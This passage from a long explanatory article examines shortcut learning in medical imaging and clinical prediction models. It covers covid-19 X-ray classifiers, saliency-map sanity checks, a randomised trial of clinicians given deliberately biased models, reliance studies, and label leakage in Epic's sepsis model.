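| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the training hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the network scored as well in Indiana as it did on images from those hospitals. When the rates were unequal, its score at the training hospitals rose, whichever hospital had more pneumonia, but its score in Indiana did not. The apparent decline in Indiana could be chance, since there were only 39 cases, but the gains at the training hospitals are far too large to be chance. A developer who saw only the scores from the training hospitals would have picked the third network, which had the lowest score in Indiana.

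Another network, trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The small metal letters that technicians place in a corner to mark left or right were a strong cue, but the network could identify the hospital without them. When Zech and colleagues divided the NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so cropping the corners would not solve the problem.

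Training at a single hospital doesn't solve the problem either. A network separated Mount Sinai's ward patients from its emergency patients without error in 6,254 portable X-rays. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%), so a model could use the make of the scanner as a shortcut there too. Zech and colleagues noticed the reversed images only when they checked the images by hand.

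Some shortcuts would work even on X-rays from other hospitals. If doctors everywhere use portable machines for their sickest patients, a model that detects the machine will do well at any hospital, but it will be little help in deciding which of two bedridden patients has pneumonia. This matters for frail old people, who are probably more likely than others to have their X-rays taken in bed.

### Covid-19 models and the letter in the corner

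In the first year of the covid-19 pandemic, many groups reported networks that detected the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such models and found that the training data were close to the worst possible, because all the positive images came from one source and all the negative ones from another. Any difference between the sources, medical or not, therefore separated the positives from the negatives perfectly. In the first of their two datasets, the positives were 408 X-rays gathered from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and the negatives were the 112,120 NIH images that Zech and colleagues had used.

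In the second dataset, one hospital had supplied the negative images and several had supplied the positives, at different times. The dataset had looked safer because all its images came from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues trained models on each dataset and tested them on the other. One group of models fell from an AUROC of 0.992 on its own dataset to 0.76 on the other, and the second group fell from 0.995 to 0.70. Simpler networks did no better. The gap remained when the Valencia images counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of covid-19 on them, so infected patients with normal-looking lungs did not explain the drop.

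Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the left-right markers, arrows from a published figure, the edges of the image or the diaphragm, which suggested that the models were using these features instead. DeGrave and colleagues tested two of these suspicions by editing images. In one test, they swapped the markers between a covid-positive and a covid-negative X-ray. The predicted probability of covid-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50% in the negative X-ray. In the positive one it hardly moved, from almost 100% to 99%, although the odds fell by a factor of nearly 300. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, which had much smaller effects.

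The second edit concerned posture. The shoulders tended to appear at the upper border of the positive images and slightly lower in the negative ones. When DeGrave and colleagues moved a healthy patient's shoulders to the top corners, the predicted probability rose from about 0.001% to 0.8%. That is still low, but it is several hundred times higher after a change unrelated to the lungs.

The researchers concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of covid-19. The models lost about half their performance outside the training hospitals, and some of the rest could have come from shortcuts that work in many places, such as the patient's position or sex. Nobody measured how much these shortcuts contributed, so this estimate is less certain than the results of the editing experiments.

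In an interview with Physics World (*Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*), DeGrave and Janizek recommended that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases. This prevents the worst case, in which a model can tell positive from negative cases by the hospital alone. But Zech's experiment suggests that the proportion of positive cases would also have to be similar across hospitals, or that developers would have to correct for the difference.

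### Equal scores, different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) show in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that two models trained in the same way on the same data may fail in different ways, so the data alone may not determine which shortcut a model learns. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on the test set, and they argue that chance then decides which one the developer gets. Rudin based the case for readable models on this same abundance of good models, but here it is a drawback.

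In one experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that shows up in photographs. The models differed only in the random numbers used to start the last stage of training. Their AUROCs were similar on an ordinary test set of 3,712 images, but varied significantly more on 287 images from a type of camera not used in training. The researchers also compared the calibration of two of the models. The calibration curves were nearly identical for the four familiar camera types and clearly different for the new one.

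A similar experiment with ten models for skin conditions gave weaker results. The models' accuracy varied more on some skin types than overall, but the extra variation was hard to attribute to chance for only one skin type. D'Amour and colleagues call this analysis exploratory.

*Elbow trauma in children* reports a similar example with broken bones, although its two models are not known to be a pair of this kind. On internal data, the first model had an AUROC of 0.983 and the second 0.975, a difference that few buyers would care about. On 120 external patients, the scores were 0.916 and 0.793. Of the 61 children with normal elbows, the first model raised a false alarm for 12 and the second for 32.

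An external test therefore applies only to the particular trained model that was tested. If the manufacturer retrains the model, the hospital should probably test it again, even if the training method and the result on the usual test set are the same.

### From the gradient to Grad-CAM

The simplest kind of heatmap, or saliency map, uses the gradient. The network turns the image *x* into a score *S* for a diagnosis, such as pneumonia. For each pixel, a computer then calculates how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter:

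*E*(*x*) = ∂*S* / ∂*x*

This takes one backward pass through the network, using the same technique as training. The software shows the size of each result as a colour, and the pixels with the largest values appear brightest.

Suppose that an image has two pixels and the model computes *S* = 3*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂. The gradient is 3 for the first pixel and 0.5 for the second, whatever the image looks like. If the first pixel is black (*x*₁ = 0), it adds nothing to the score but still appears brighter than the second on a map of the gradients. This is because the gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a small change in a pixel, not how much the pixel contributes to the score. In a deep network, the gradient can also be close to zero for the shadow that determined the model's output, because making the shadow slightly denser would barely change the score.

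Several methods are meant to correct this. One multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value. Another, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a path from a neutral image, such as a black one, to the real X-ray. DeGrave and colleagues used a variant that starts from many real X-rays of patients without covid-19, so the map shows how, in the model's calculation, the image differs from those X-rays.

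Grad-CAM, probably the best-known method in medical imaging, works on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. By that point the network has reduced the image to a stack of small grids called feature maps, often 7 by 7 cells each. Each map records where a certain pattern occurs in the image. The method has three steps.

1. For each feature map *A*ᵏ, calculate the gradient of the score in every cell and take the average over all *Z* cells: αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*S* / ∂*A*ᵏᵢⱼ. This is the weight of that pattern for the diagnosis.
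2. In every cell, multiply each feature map by its weight, add the products and replace negative sums with zero: *L*ᵢⱼ = max(0, Σₖ αₖ*A*ᵏᵢⱼ).
3. Enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the X-ray and lay it over the picture.

If a pattern with a weight of 0.5 has a value of 2 in the lower left lung, the lung gets 0.5 × 2 = 1. If a second pattern with a weight of 1 has a value of 3 in a corner of the image, the corner gets 1 × 3 = 3 and appears three times as bright as the lung on the map. With a 7 by 7 grid, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of the input, so the map can't outline anything small.

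Grad-CAM shows which regions raised the score, but not what in those regions raised it. A highlighted area over the lower lung could indicate pneumonia, fluid from heart failure, or an electrode stuck to the chest. In the elbow study, one map highlighted a bony spur on a six-year-old girl's upper arm. The spur was harmless, but the model classified it as a fracture. A surgeon who looked at the spot could have corrected the error, but the map would have looked the same if the bone had been broken.

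### Scrambling the model to test the map

A saliency map that looks sensible may depend little on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and redrawing the map at each stage. The randomised network can no longer classify anything, so a map that describes the network should change.

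The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each layer and produces crisp pictures, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps barely changed even when nothing of the trained network was left. Adebayo and colleagues found that these maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Guided Backpropagation had done well on other measures of explanation quality, which suggests that those measures reflected something other than a map's dependence on the trained network.

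With integrated gradients and gradient-times-pixel, scrambling destroyed the pattern of positive and negative values almost at once, but a person could still make out the photographed bird in the map. This is because multiplying by the pixel values copies the image into the map regardless of the model.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels, so that the network could only memorise its examples, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. They point out that if a map stays the same when diagnoses are assigned to CT scans at random, it explains nothing about the relationship between a scan and its diagnosis.

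*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that whether a saliency method passes the test depends on the images used. When a photograph shows a single bird, the bird's outline is a reasonable map for almost any model. The 2021 tests used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, Guided Backpropagation passed because it highlighted the right object and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. A chest X-ray has ribs, a heart, lungs and markers, and a pass or a failure on photographs may not carry over to it. It seems safest to repeat the test on the model and images that the hospital uses.

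Researchers still use the check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that cuts an image into patches, and found that the model's maps changed greatly after scrambling. The study did not use medical images. Even with medical images, passing the check would show only that a map depends on the model, which is not enough to tell a doctor what the model used.

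Arun and colleagues (2021) applied such tests to chest X-rays in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They examined eight methods on images of pneumonia and collapsed lungs. They scrambled the networks' weights, compared maps from different network designs, and checked whether the maps covered the abnormality. They also tested repeatability by training the same network twice from different random starting points and comparing the maps. Every method failed at least one test. But poor repeatability could mean either that the map is unreliable or that the two networks really use different features, as the work of D'Amour and colleagues would suggest.

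*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists at marking where each of ten findings appeared in the image. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven methods were worse than the radiologists, especially for findings that were small or had a complicated shape.

This is a good reason not to use a heatmap to locate the disease. It is weaker evidence about whether heatmaps are faithful to the model, because a faithful heatmap of a model that relies on the letter in the corner would score zero. Clinicians tend to like heatmaps, but *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a review of 51 studies, found that heatmaps' effect on decisions is less clear.

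### Altering the picture until the diagnosis flips

A counterfactual image is a copy of the patient's X-ray, changed just enough for the model to give the opposite diagnosis. Comparing it with the original can show what kind of change affects the model's diagnosis, such as a darker spot or a different marker, whereas a heatmap would show only the location.

DeGrave and colleagues made such images for their covid-19 models with two generator networks, one that turns negative X-rays into images resembling positive ones and one that does the reverse. Each generator is trained against another network, which is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, until the fakes are hard to detect. A penalty for any difference between an original image and the version that has passed through both generators discourages them from redrawing the whole chest when a smaller change would do.

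The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, so the images did contain real signs of disease. They also added and removed left-right markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The generators had learned how two collections of images differed, but a particular model might not use all of those differences. DeGrave and colleagues therefore fed the altered images back into their covid-19 models, which reliably gave the opposite diagnosis. This showed that the changes together were enough to flip the result, but they still needed the swapping experiment to find out whether the marker mattered by itself.

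DeGrave, Cai and colleagues later adapted the method for skin cancer in *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (2023). They examined five models that distinguish melanoma from harmless spots that resemble it. They generated pairs of images that the model classified differently, and dermatologists described in medical terms how the images in each pair differed. The models relied partly on the pattern of pigment in the spot, which dermatologists also use, and partly on the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. Skin texture changes with age, so a model that uses it might classify an old patient's mole differently for no good reason, although this would need to be tested separately.

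This method needs dermatologists because a computer can list the pixels that differ but can't tell whether the difference is a medical sign. However, the dermatologists can judge only what the generator draws. If a model relies on a trace of image compression too faint to see, they will not report it.

### Looking for shortcuts in the data

Developers can also search for shortcuts before they train a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses models, called detectives, that each respond to one cue, such as the sharpness or contrast of the image. If a detective can separate the positive X-rays from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method can find only the cues for which someone has built a detective. It found both shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular public collection assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three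 collections curated by medical professionals.

AutoQC, a free set of programs released in 2025, checks large collections of chest X-rays and picks out images for a person to review. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes shortcuts as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found hardly any covid-19 imaging models fit for clinical use. It adds that more data does not necessarily help. This agrees with Zech's result, because a larger pooled collection with the same difference in rates contains the same shortcut.

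Researchers disagree about how much explanations should count. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explanation should be a precondition for clinical use, because an external test can miss a shortcut that works at every hospital. Afroogh and colleagues would instead have qualified experts verify a model's predictions against real outcomes, and they accept explanation methods mainly as tools for debugging. The covid-19 study gives some support to both positions. The researchers learned where to look from the heatmaps, which they could not have done from an AUROC. But the firmest evidence came from swapping the markers, which tests the model's behaviour and does not rely on the heatmap being right.

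Many imaging models for older patients have not yet had either kind of check. *Artificial intelligence, explainable deep learning, and generative models for osteoporosis* reviewed 58 studies of models for osteoporosis, the loss of bone that leads to many fractures in old age. Only eight reported comparable AUROCs. The median internal AUROC was 0.94, slightly above the 0.931 that Zech's pooled model reached before it was tested on X-rays from Indiana.

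## Clinicians given a model that took old age for pneumonia

The researchers who found that covid-19 models relied on the letters in the corner of the X-ray could check a suspicious heatmap by editing images and running the model again. A doctor on a ward can't do that and has only the model's score and perhaps a heatmap to go by.

Many developers have hoped that a heatmap would be enough for clinicians to notice when a model relies on the wrong evidence. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, a 2025 study of bone X-rays, included heatmaps so that participants could judge whether the model's output came from the right part of the image. The US Food and Drug Administration also asks developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. A University of Michigan group's model, described in *Combining chest X-rays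 and electronic health record (EHR) data using machine learning* (2021), relied partly on pacemakers to detect heart failure, so it might miss the disease in patients without one. The group suggested that clinicians might recognise such a shortcut and discount the model's output. In 2023 the group published a randomised test of this idea.

### A trial with deliberately faulty models

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Their median age was 34. The researchers showed them nine vignettes, or short case descriptions, of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot supply the blood with enough oxygen or remove enough carbon dioxide. Each vignette gave the patient's symptoms, physical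 examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray.

For every patient, the participants judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) had caused the breathing failure, and a patient could have more than one of these. The distinction matters because the treatments differ. Antibiotics, for example, help against bacterial pneumonia but not heart failure. Accuracy was the share of these judgments that agreed with the reference diagnosis, so answering yes or no by coin toss would score about 50%.

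Participants saw two vignettes without a model, as a baseline. In six others, they also saw a model's score from 0 to 100 for each of the three diagnoses. Three of these used a standard model and three used one that the researchers had deliberately biased, and participants did not know which was which. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heatmaps with the scores and 231 to see the scores alone. The heatmaps were made with Grad-CAM and appeared only when a score was above 50.

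The trial's registry record, which the website Syfrah reproduces, describes the biased models. Each participant met one of them:

- The pneumonia model gave a high score to every patient aged 80 or over.
- The heart failure model gave a high score to every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more.
- The COPD model gave a high score whenever the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray.

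In each case the scores for the other two diagnoses came from the standard model.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the researchers built the pneumonia model by training a network to predict age and presenting its output to participants as a prediction of pneumonia. The network used bone density, which falls with age. On one patient's X-ray, the heatmap highlighted the collarbones, chest bones and spine, but not the lungs. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some participants diagnosed it. The standard model's heatmap for a patient who did have pneumonia highlighted part of the lung.

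The bias is extreme, but clinicians could easily overlook it. Pneumonia is common in old age, so a high score for an 84-year-old is unsurprising. If heart failure is causing fluid to build up in the patient's lungs, a model that gives everyone of that age a high score cannot help clinicians tell the two diseases apart.

### What the figures establish

Without a model, the participants were right in 73.0% of their judgments. The table shows how their accuracy changed when they saw a model's scores. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data.

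| Model | Heatmaps | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard | Yes | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased | No | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased | Yes | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

None of the four intervals includes zero, so the standard model made clinicians more accurate and the biased models made them less accurate, whether or not they saw heatmaps.

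The effect of the heatmaps is much less certain. With a biased model, participants who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't (the table gives 2.2 because of rounding), with an interval from −2.7 to +7.2. The heatmaps may therefore have reduced accuracy slightly further or recovered nearly two thirds of the loss. Jabbour and colleagues showed that heatmaps fell well short of restoring the lost accuracy, since participants who had them were still at least 4.9 points below their baseline, but did not prove that heatmaps are useless against a biased model.

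The same caution applies to the standard model. The University of Michigan reports a gain of 4.4 points with heatmaps and "only" 2.9 without them, but the 1.5-point difference is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure and could easily be due to chance.

The average loss of 11.3 points may also understate the effect on the diagnosis that the researchers tampered with, because only one score in three was biased. If the whole loss came from that diagnosis, accuracy on it fell by about 34 points.

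Whether such a model does more good than harm depends on how many patients the bias affects. Suppose that a hospital uses the pneumonia model without heatmaps, that clinicians gain 2.9 points on patients under 80, and that they lose 11.3 points on everyone else. If one patient in ten is 80 or over, average accuracy rises by about 1.5 points, and the hospital may conclude that the model works. On a geriatric ward where half the patients are that old, it falls by about 4 points. The gains and losses cancel out when about one patient in five is 80 or over, or one in three if the clinicians also have heatmaps. (These are rough figures, since they ignore the confidence intervals and the measured loss is an average over all three kinds of bias.)

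### Why the highlighted bones did not help

One possible reason is that clinicians did not know how to read the heatmaps. Every participant knew that pneumonia affects the lungs, but to reject the score they also had to know that the colours were meant to show what it was based on, and that colour on the collarbones meant it was based on something other than pneumonia. Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, said that a clinician must understand both the explanation and "what the explanation is communicating". People may also overestimate their understanding. In a study of 27 ophthalmologists that Ud Din and colleagues describe in their review, the doctors often rated their understanding of a model's outputs higher than their actual comprehension.

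Automation bias is another possible explanation. Psychologists distinguish between acting on wrong advice and overlooking a problem because the machine did not flag it. The trial provides strong evidence of the first, even when participants saw no heatmaps. They had the same kinds of information about the patients as at baseline, yet a false score made them much less accurate. If they had largely made up their minds once they saw the score, the heatmap came too late. In an eye-tracking study that Ud Din and colleagues cite, physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the model's advice was unsafe than when it was safe, which fits this account.

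The third possibility is that the heatmap did not contain the information the clinicians needed. Grad-CAM shows which parts of an image influenced the model's score, but not why. To identify the fault from a highlighted collarbone, a participant would have had to think of bone density, connect it with age, and suspect that the model was estimating age. A statement such as "This score depends mainly on the patient's apparent age" would have been much easier to use. For the COPD model, even a very attentive reader might have found nothing, because a filter can change the whole image, leaving no specific location for a heatmap to highlight.

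The trial can't distinguish between these explanations, because it measured whether the final diagnoses were right, not what participants thought the model was doing. The explanations also call for different remedies. Training might help a clinician who doesn't know what the colours mean, but it would not add the missing reason to the picture.

### What a vignette leaves out

The participants could not examine the patient again, order another test, ask a colleague, or wait a day to see whether the antibiotics were working. Their mistakes could not harm a patient, so they may have followed the score more readily than they would on a ward. But they were not tired or interrupted, and could concentrate on one case at a time.

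The models were also worse than most hospitals would tolerate. Half of the vignettes that included a model's prediction used a biased model, and the bias applied to every patient in the affected group. Real shortcuts are usually weaker and therefore harder to spot in a single case. But a clinician who used the pneumonia model for months might notice that it gave all the old patients high scores, which would be hard to notice in three vignettes. Ud Din and colleagues found no study that followed clinicians for long enough to show whether they learn when to trust a model.

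Only four of the 51 studies in the review took place in clinical practice or something close to it. In one, 45 emergency physicians received predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps while reading chest X-rays for covid-19. According to the review, the physicians did not change their diagnoses. In another, doctors at three centres became significantly more accurate at grading narrowing of the neck arteries when they used a model that came with explanations. Neither result shows how a ward team would respond to a model that is systematically wrong about the oldest patients.

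### Other trials of explained images

An experiment with 35 neurosurgeons separated the effect of a model's prediction from that of its heatmap. Ud Din and colleagues rate it among the most reliable in their review. Each surgeon graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans, first alone, then with the prediction, and finally with the heatmap as well. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% when the heatmap was added. Only the first increase was statistically significant. If every surgeon read every scan, the second amounts to about seven more correct readings out of 875. The heatmaps changed some decisions, but 31% of those changes were wrong.

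A weakness of this design is that the heatmap always came last, after the surgeons had seen the scan and the prediction, so it had less room to make a difference. The design is still better than that of *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, in which only three radiologists read the scans, first without Grad-CAM heatmaps and then again with them. Accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% with the heatmaps, but some of the gain may come from having seen the scans before.

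Small studies like this are typical, and the median study in the review had ten clinicians. The reviewers judged about 60% of the studies to be at high risk of bias. The 51 studies had 861 participants in total, less than twice as many as the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, which the review did not include.

The results also depend on what researchers measure. Of 33 studies that tested whether explanations increased clinicians' trust, 24 found that they did. Only six studies explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases that the model had got wrong, and only two of those found a benefit. In one study with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations of breast cancer predictions made diagnoses less accurate. The review discusses a mammography experiment separately because the researchers had drawn its explanations by hand. In that experiment, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions,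 and neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical details reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions.

Both studies that found a safety benefit made clinicians compare alternatives. One showed them similar past cases, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. The other presented evidence for and against a diagnosis. Ud Din and colleagues think such comparisons keep clinicians reasoning for themselves, whereas a heatmap lets them be passive. This is plausible, but the two studies had only 16 and 10 participants.

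### Advice wrongly followed and advice wrongly ignored

Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), this did more harm than following incorrect advice. In each of three sessions, 125 participants from ten countries looked for bleeding inside the skull on the same 50 CT scans. They had no AI advice in one session, a prediction in another, and a prediction with annotations on the scan in the other. The order of the three conditions was random, which avoids the main weakness of the neurosurgeons' experiment. Participants tended to reject correct advice when they were uncertain. Annotations made them less likely to do so, and helped most on difficult scans that showed bleeding.

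The journal version appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 50 of the participants were radiologists and 75 were other doctors or trainees, and that the advice was right in 80% of cases. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28), which would raise the accuracy of a reader who is right 80% of the time to about 88%. But the odds ratio compares annotated advice with no advice, and only for cases in which the advice was correct, so it includes the benefit of the prediction itself and leaves out any harm from annotations that made wrong advice more convincing.

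The study used a different task from the Michigan trial, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Bleeding is visible at a particular spot on a scan, so a reader who sees the annotation can check that spot. Pneumonia, heart failure and COPD can be hard to tell apart on an X-ray, and the diagnosis also depends on the patient's history and blood tests. The proportion of wrong advice matters too. When 40 of 50 pieces of advice are correct, readers have four times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice. A reader who rejects 10% of the correct advice and accepts 30% of the wrong advice will reject four correct pieces and accept three wrong ones, even though this reader is three times as likely to make a mistake when the advice is wrong.

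Researchers call it appropriate reliance when people follow advice that is right and reject advice that is wrong. To measure it, they have to include cases in which they know the advice to be wrong and calculate two rates:

- overreliance = wrong advice accepted / all wrong advice given
- underreliance = correct advice rejected / all correct advice given

Recording clinicians' own diagnoses before showing them the model's advice helps distinguish those misled by the advice from those who would have made the same mistake alone. But clinicians who have committed to an answer may be less willing to change it, so recording it first can affect the result.

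Overall accuracy can hide a change in both rates. In this invented example, the advice is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and the explanation makes all the advice more persuasive.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice rejected | 12 of 80 (15%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Wrong advice accepted | 8 of 20 (40%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Total errors | 20 | 20 |

Researchers who reported only accuracy in a trial would conclude that the explanation had no effect. If the same clinicians worked on a ward where half the advice was wrong, as it might be for patients over 80, the explanation would raise their error rate from 27.5% to 35%.

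Ignoring a model is sometimes reasonable. According to AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?*, Cody Savage of the University of Maryland and colleagues found that radiologists alone detected bleeding in the skull better than an AI tool alone. They also found that using the tool made radiologists neither more accurate nor faster. If clinicians are better than a model at making a diagnosis, persuading them to follow it more often may do harm.

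Another approach is to withhold advice that is likely to be wrong, so that clinicians don't have to recognise it. Jabbour's group tested this with 259 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). One group worked alone, another saw every prediction, and a third saw the predictions with a set of potentially harmful ones removed. Withholding predictions reduced the overall harm from automation bias, but clinicians missed more cases of disease. The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, then added some deliberate errors to make the selection more realistic. A system used in a hospital would have to identify its doubtful predictions without knowing the diagnosis.

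## Two hospital warning systems, one for sepsis and one built on nurses' records

Hospital warning systems score every patient on a ward at short intervals and alert staff when someone seems to be getting worse. Staff may work with such a system for years, whereas the clinicians in the Michigan trial judged nine patients each. Two American systems use data that reflect what staff have already done. A sepsis model from Epic Systems, a company that makes electronic health records, largely reflected what doctors already suspected. In a large randomised trial, fewer patients died on units that used CONCERN, a system based on how often and when nurses record observations.

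### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). Patients who get antibiotics and fluids early are more likely to survive, so a few hours' warning could be valuable.

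Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model is a logistic regression, the same kind of weighted sum that the pneumonia researchers chose in the 1990s, fitted with a penalty that keeps the weights small. Every 20 minutes it turns a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100. Epic suggests an alarm threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

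Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but an external validation from Michigan, published by Andrew Wong and colleagues in 2021, found 0.63. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a 2026 review, reports that in the Michigan study the model flagged 33% of the patients who developed sepsis, and 12% of its alarms were correct. Staff would therefore have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

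Other hospitals got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, published in June 2026, cites external AUROCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The range is partly due to differences between hospitals and partly due to which of the model's many predictions the researchers counted.

### Predictions made before treatment

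A patient who stays four days gets nearly 300 scores. To calculate one AUROC for the whole hospital, researchers usually take each patient's highest score before a cutoff time, which they have to choose. Kamran and colleagues tried three cutoff times on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of which (4.9%) involved sepsis.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Share of alarms that were correct |
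|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the definition was met and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures (which show whether bacteria are in the blood) or a lactate test (which can show that organs are short of oxygen). Only the alarms in the last row could have alerted doctors to something they had not yet acted on. Of the patients flagged in that row, 5% had sepsis, about the same share as among all patients, so the alarms did no better than picking patients at random.

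An invented case shows the difference between the rows. At 2 p.m. a nurse finds an 82-year-old man newly confused, with a fast pulse. The doctor suspects sepsis and at 2.20 orders blood cultures, a lactate test and antibiotics. The model's next run includes the antibiotic order, and his score jumps from 3 to 9. At 3.15 the laboratory results arrive and he meets the formal definition of sepsis. The usual method of evaluating the model counts this as a prediction made more than half an hour in advance, even though the doctor was already treating him for sepsis when the alarm came.

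Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the outcome slips into the inputs. It is hard to avoid in sepsis, since doctors rarely wait for a patient to meet the formal definition before starting treatment. At Michigan, a sign of treatment came before the patient met the definition in 85% of the stays with sepsis, and doctors typically ordered antibiotics 55 minutes before that point. An American quality measure also encourages hospitals to treat early. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) reports that data that make the model accurate can enter the record too late to help.

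The results for individual orders support this account. When Kamran and colleagues counted only predictions made before blood cultures, which doctors tend to order when they strongly suspect sepsis, the AUROC was 0.53. When they counted only predictions made before fluids, it was 0.61, almost the same as for predictions made before sepsis.

Leakage does not explain the whole drop. Records contain less data earlier in a stay (a median of 22 orders before treatment, against 79 when the patient met the definition), which makes prediction harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic data and past visits, but not clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. If the comparison model's drop of 0.09 shows how much harder early prediction is, roughly 0.06 of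 the Epic model's drop of 0.15 would be due to its reliance on orders. Before treatment, the comparison model was barely better than guessing, so leaving out the orders removes the leakage but doesn't by itself detect sepsis sooner.

Taking the highest score of a stay also distorts the results. Patients with sepsis stayed for a median of 268 hours and the others for 86, so the sepsis patients had about three times as many chances of a high score. This probably inflates the 0.87. Before treatment, the sepsis patients may have had fewer chances than the others, because half of them met the definition of sepsis within five hours of arriving. That would help explain an AUROC below 0.5.

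An Epic spokesperson, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, defended the model by saying that other organisations had studied it with different workflows and published on its positive effect on patients. Even a model with a poor AUROC could help patients, because an alarm may prompt a pharmacist to deliver antibiotics that a doctor ordered an hour ago. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, a September 2026 review of randomised trials, notes that the benefit of surveillance may depend on the whole chain from measurement to response. But Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which patients with sepsis got antibiotics no sooner when the hospital used the model.

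The Epic model is a readable type of model, but its formula is proprietary. Even if the weights had been public, they might not have revealed the fault. A positive weight on antibiotics looks sensible because patients on antibiotics do have sepsis more often, whereas the asthma weight in the pneumonia model looked wrong at once. To find the fault, a reviewer needs to know that antibiotic orders are among the inputs and ask when they enter the record. A short explanation beside each alarm, such as "score raised because of your antibiotic order", might also have helped, because the doctor would see at once that the alarm added no new information.

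### The revised model

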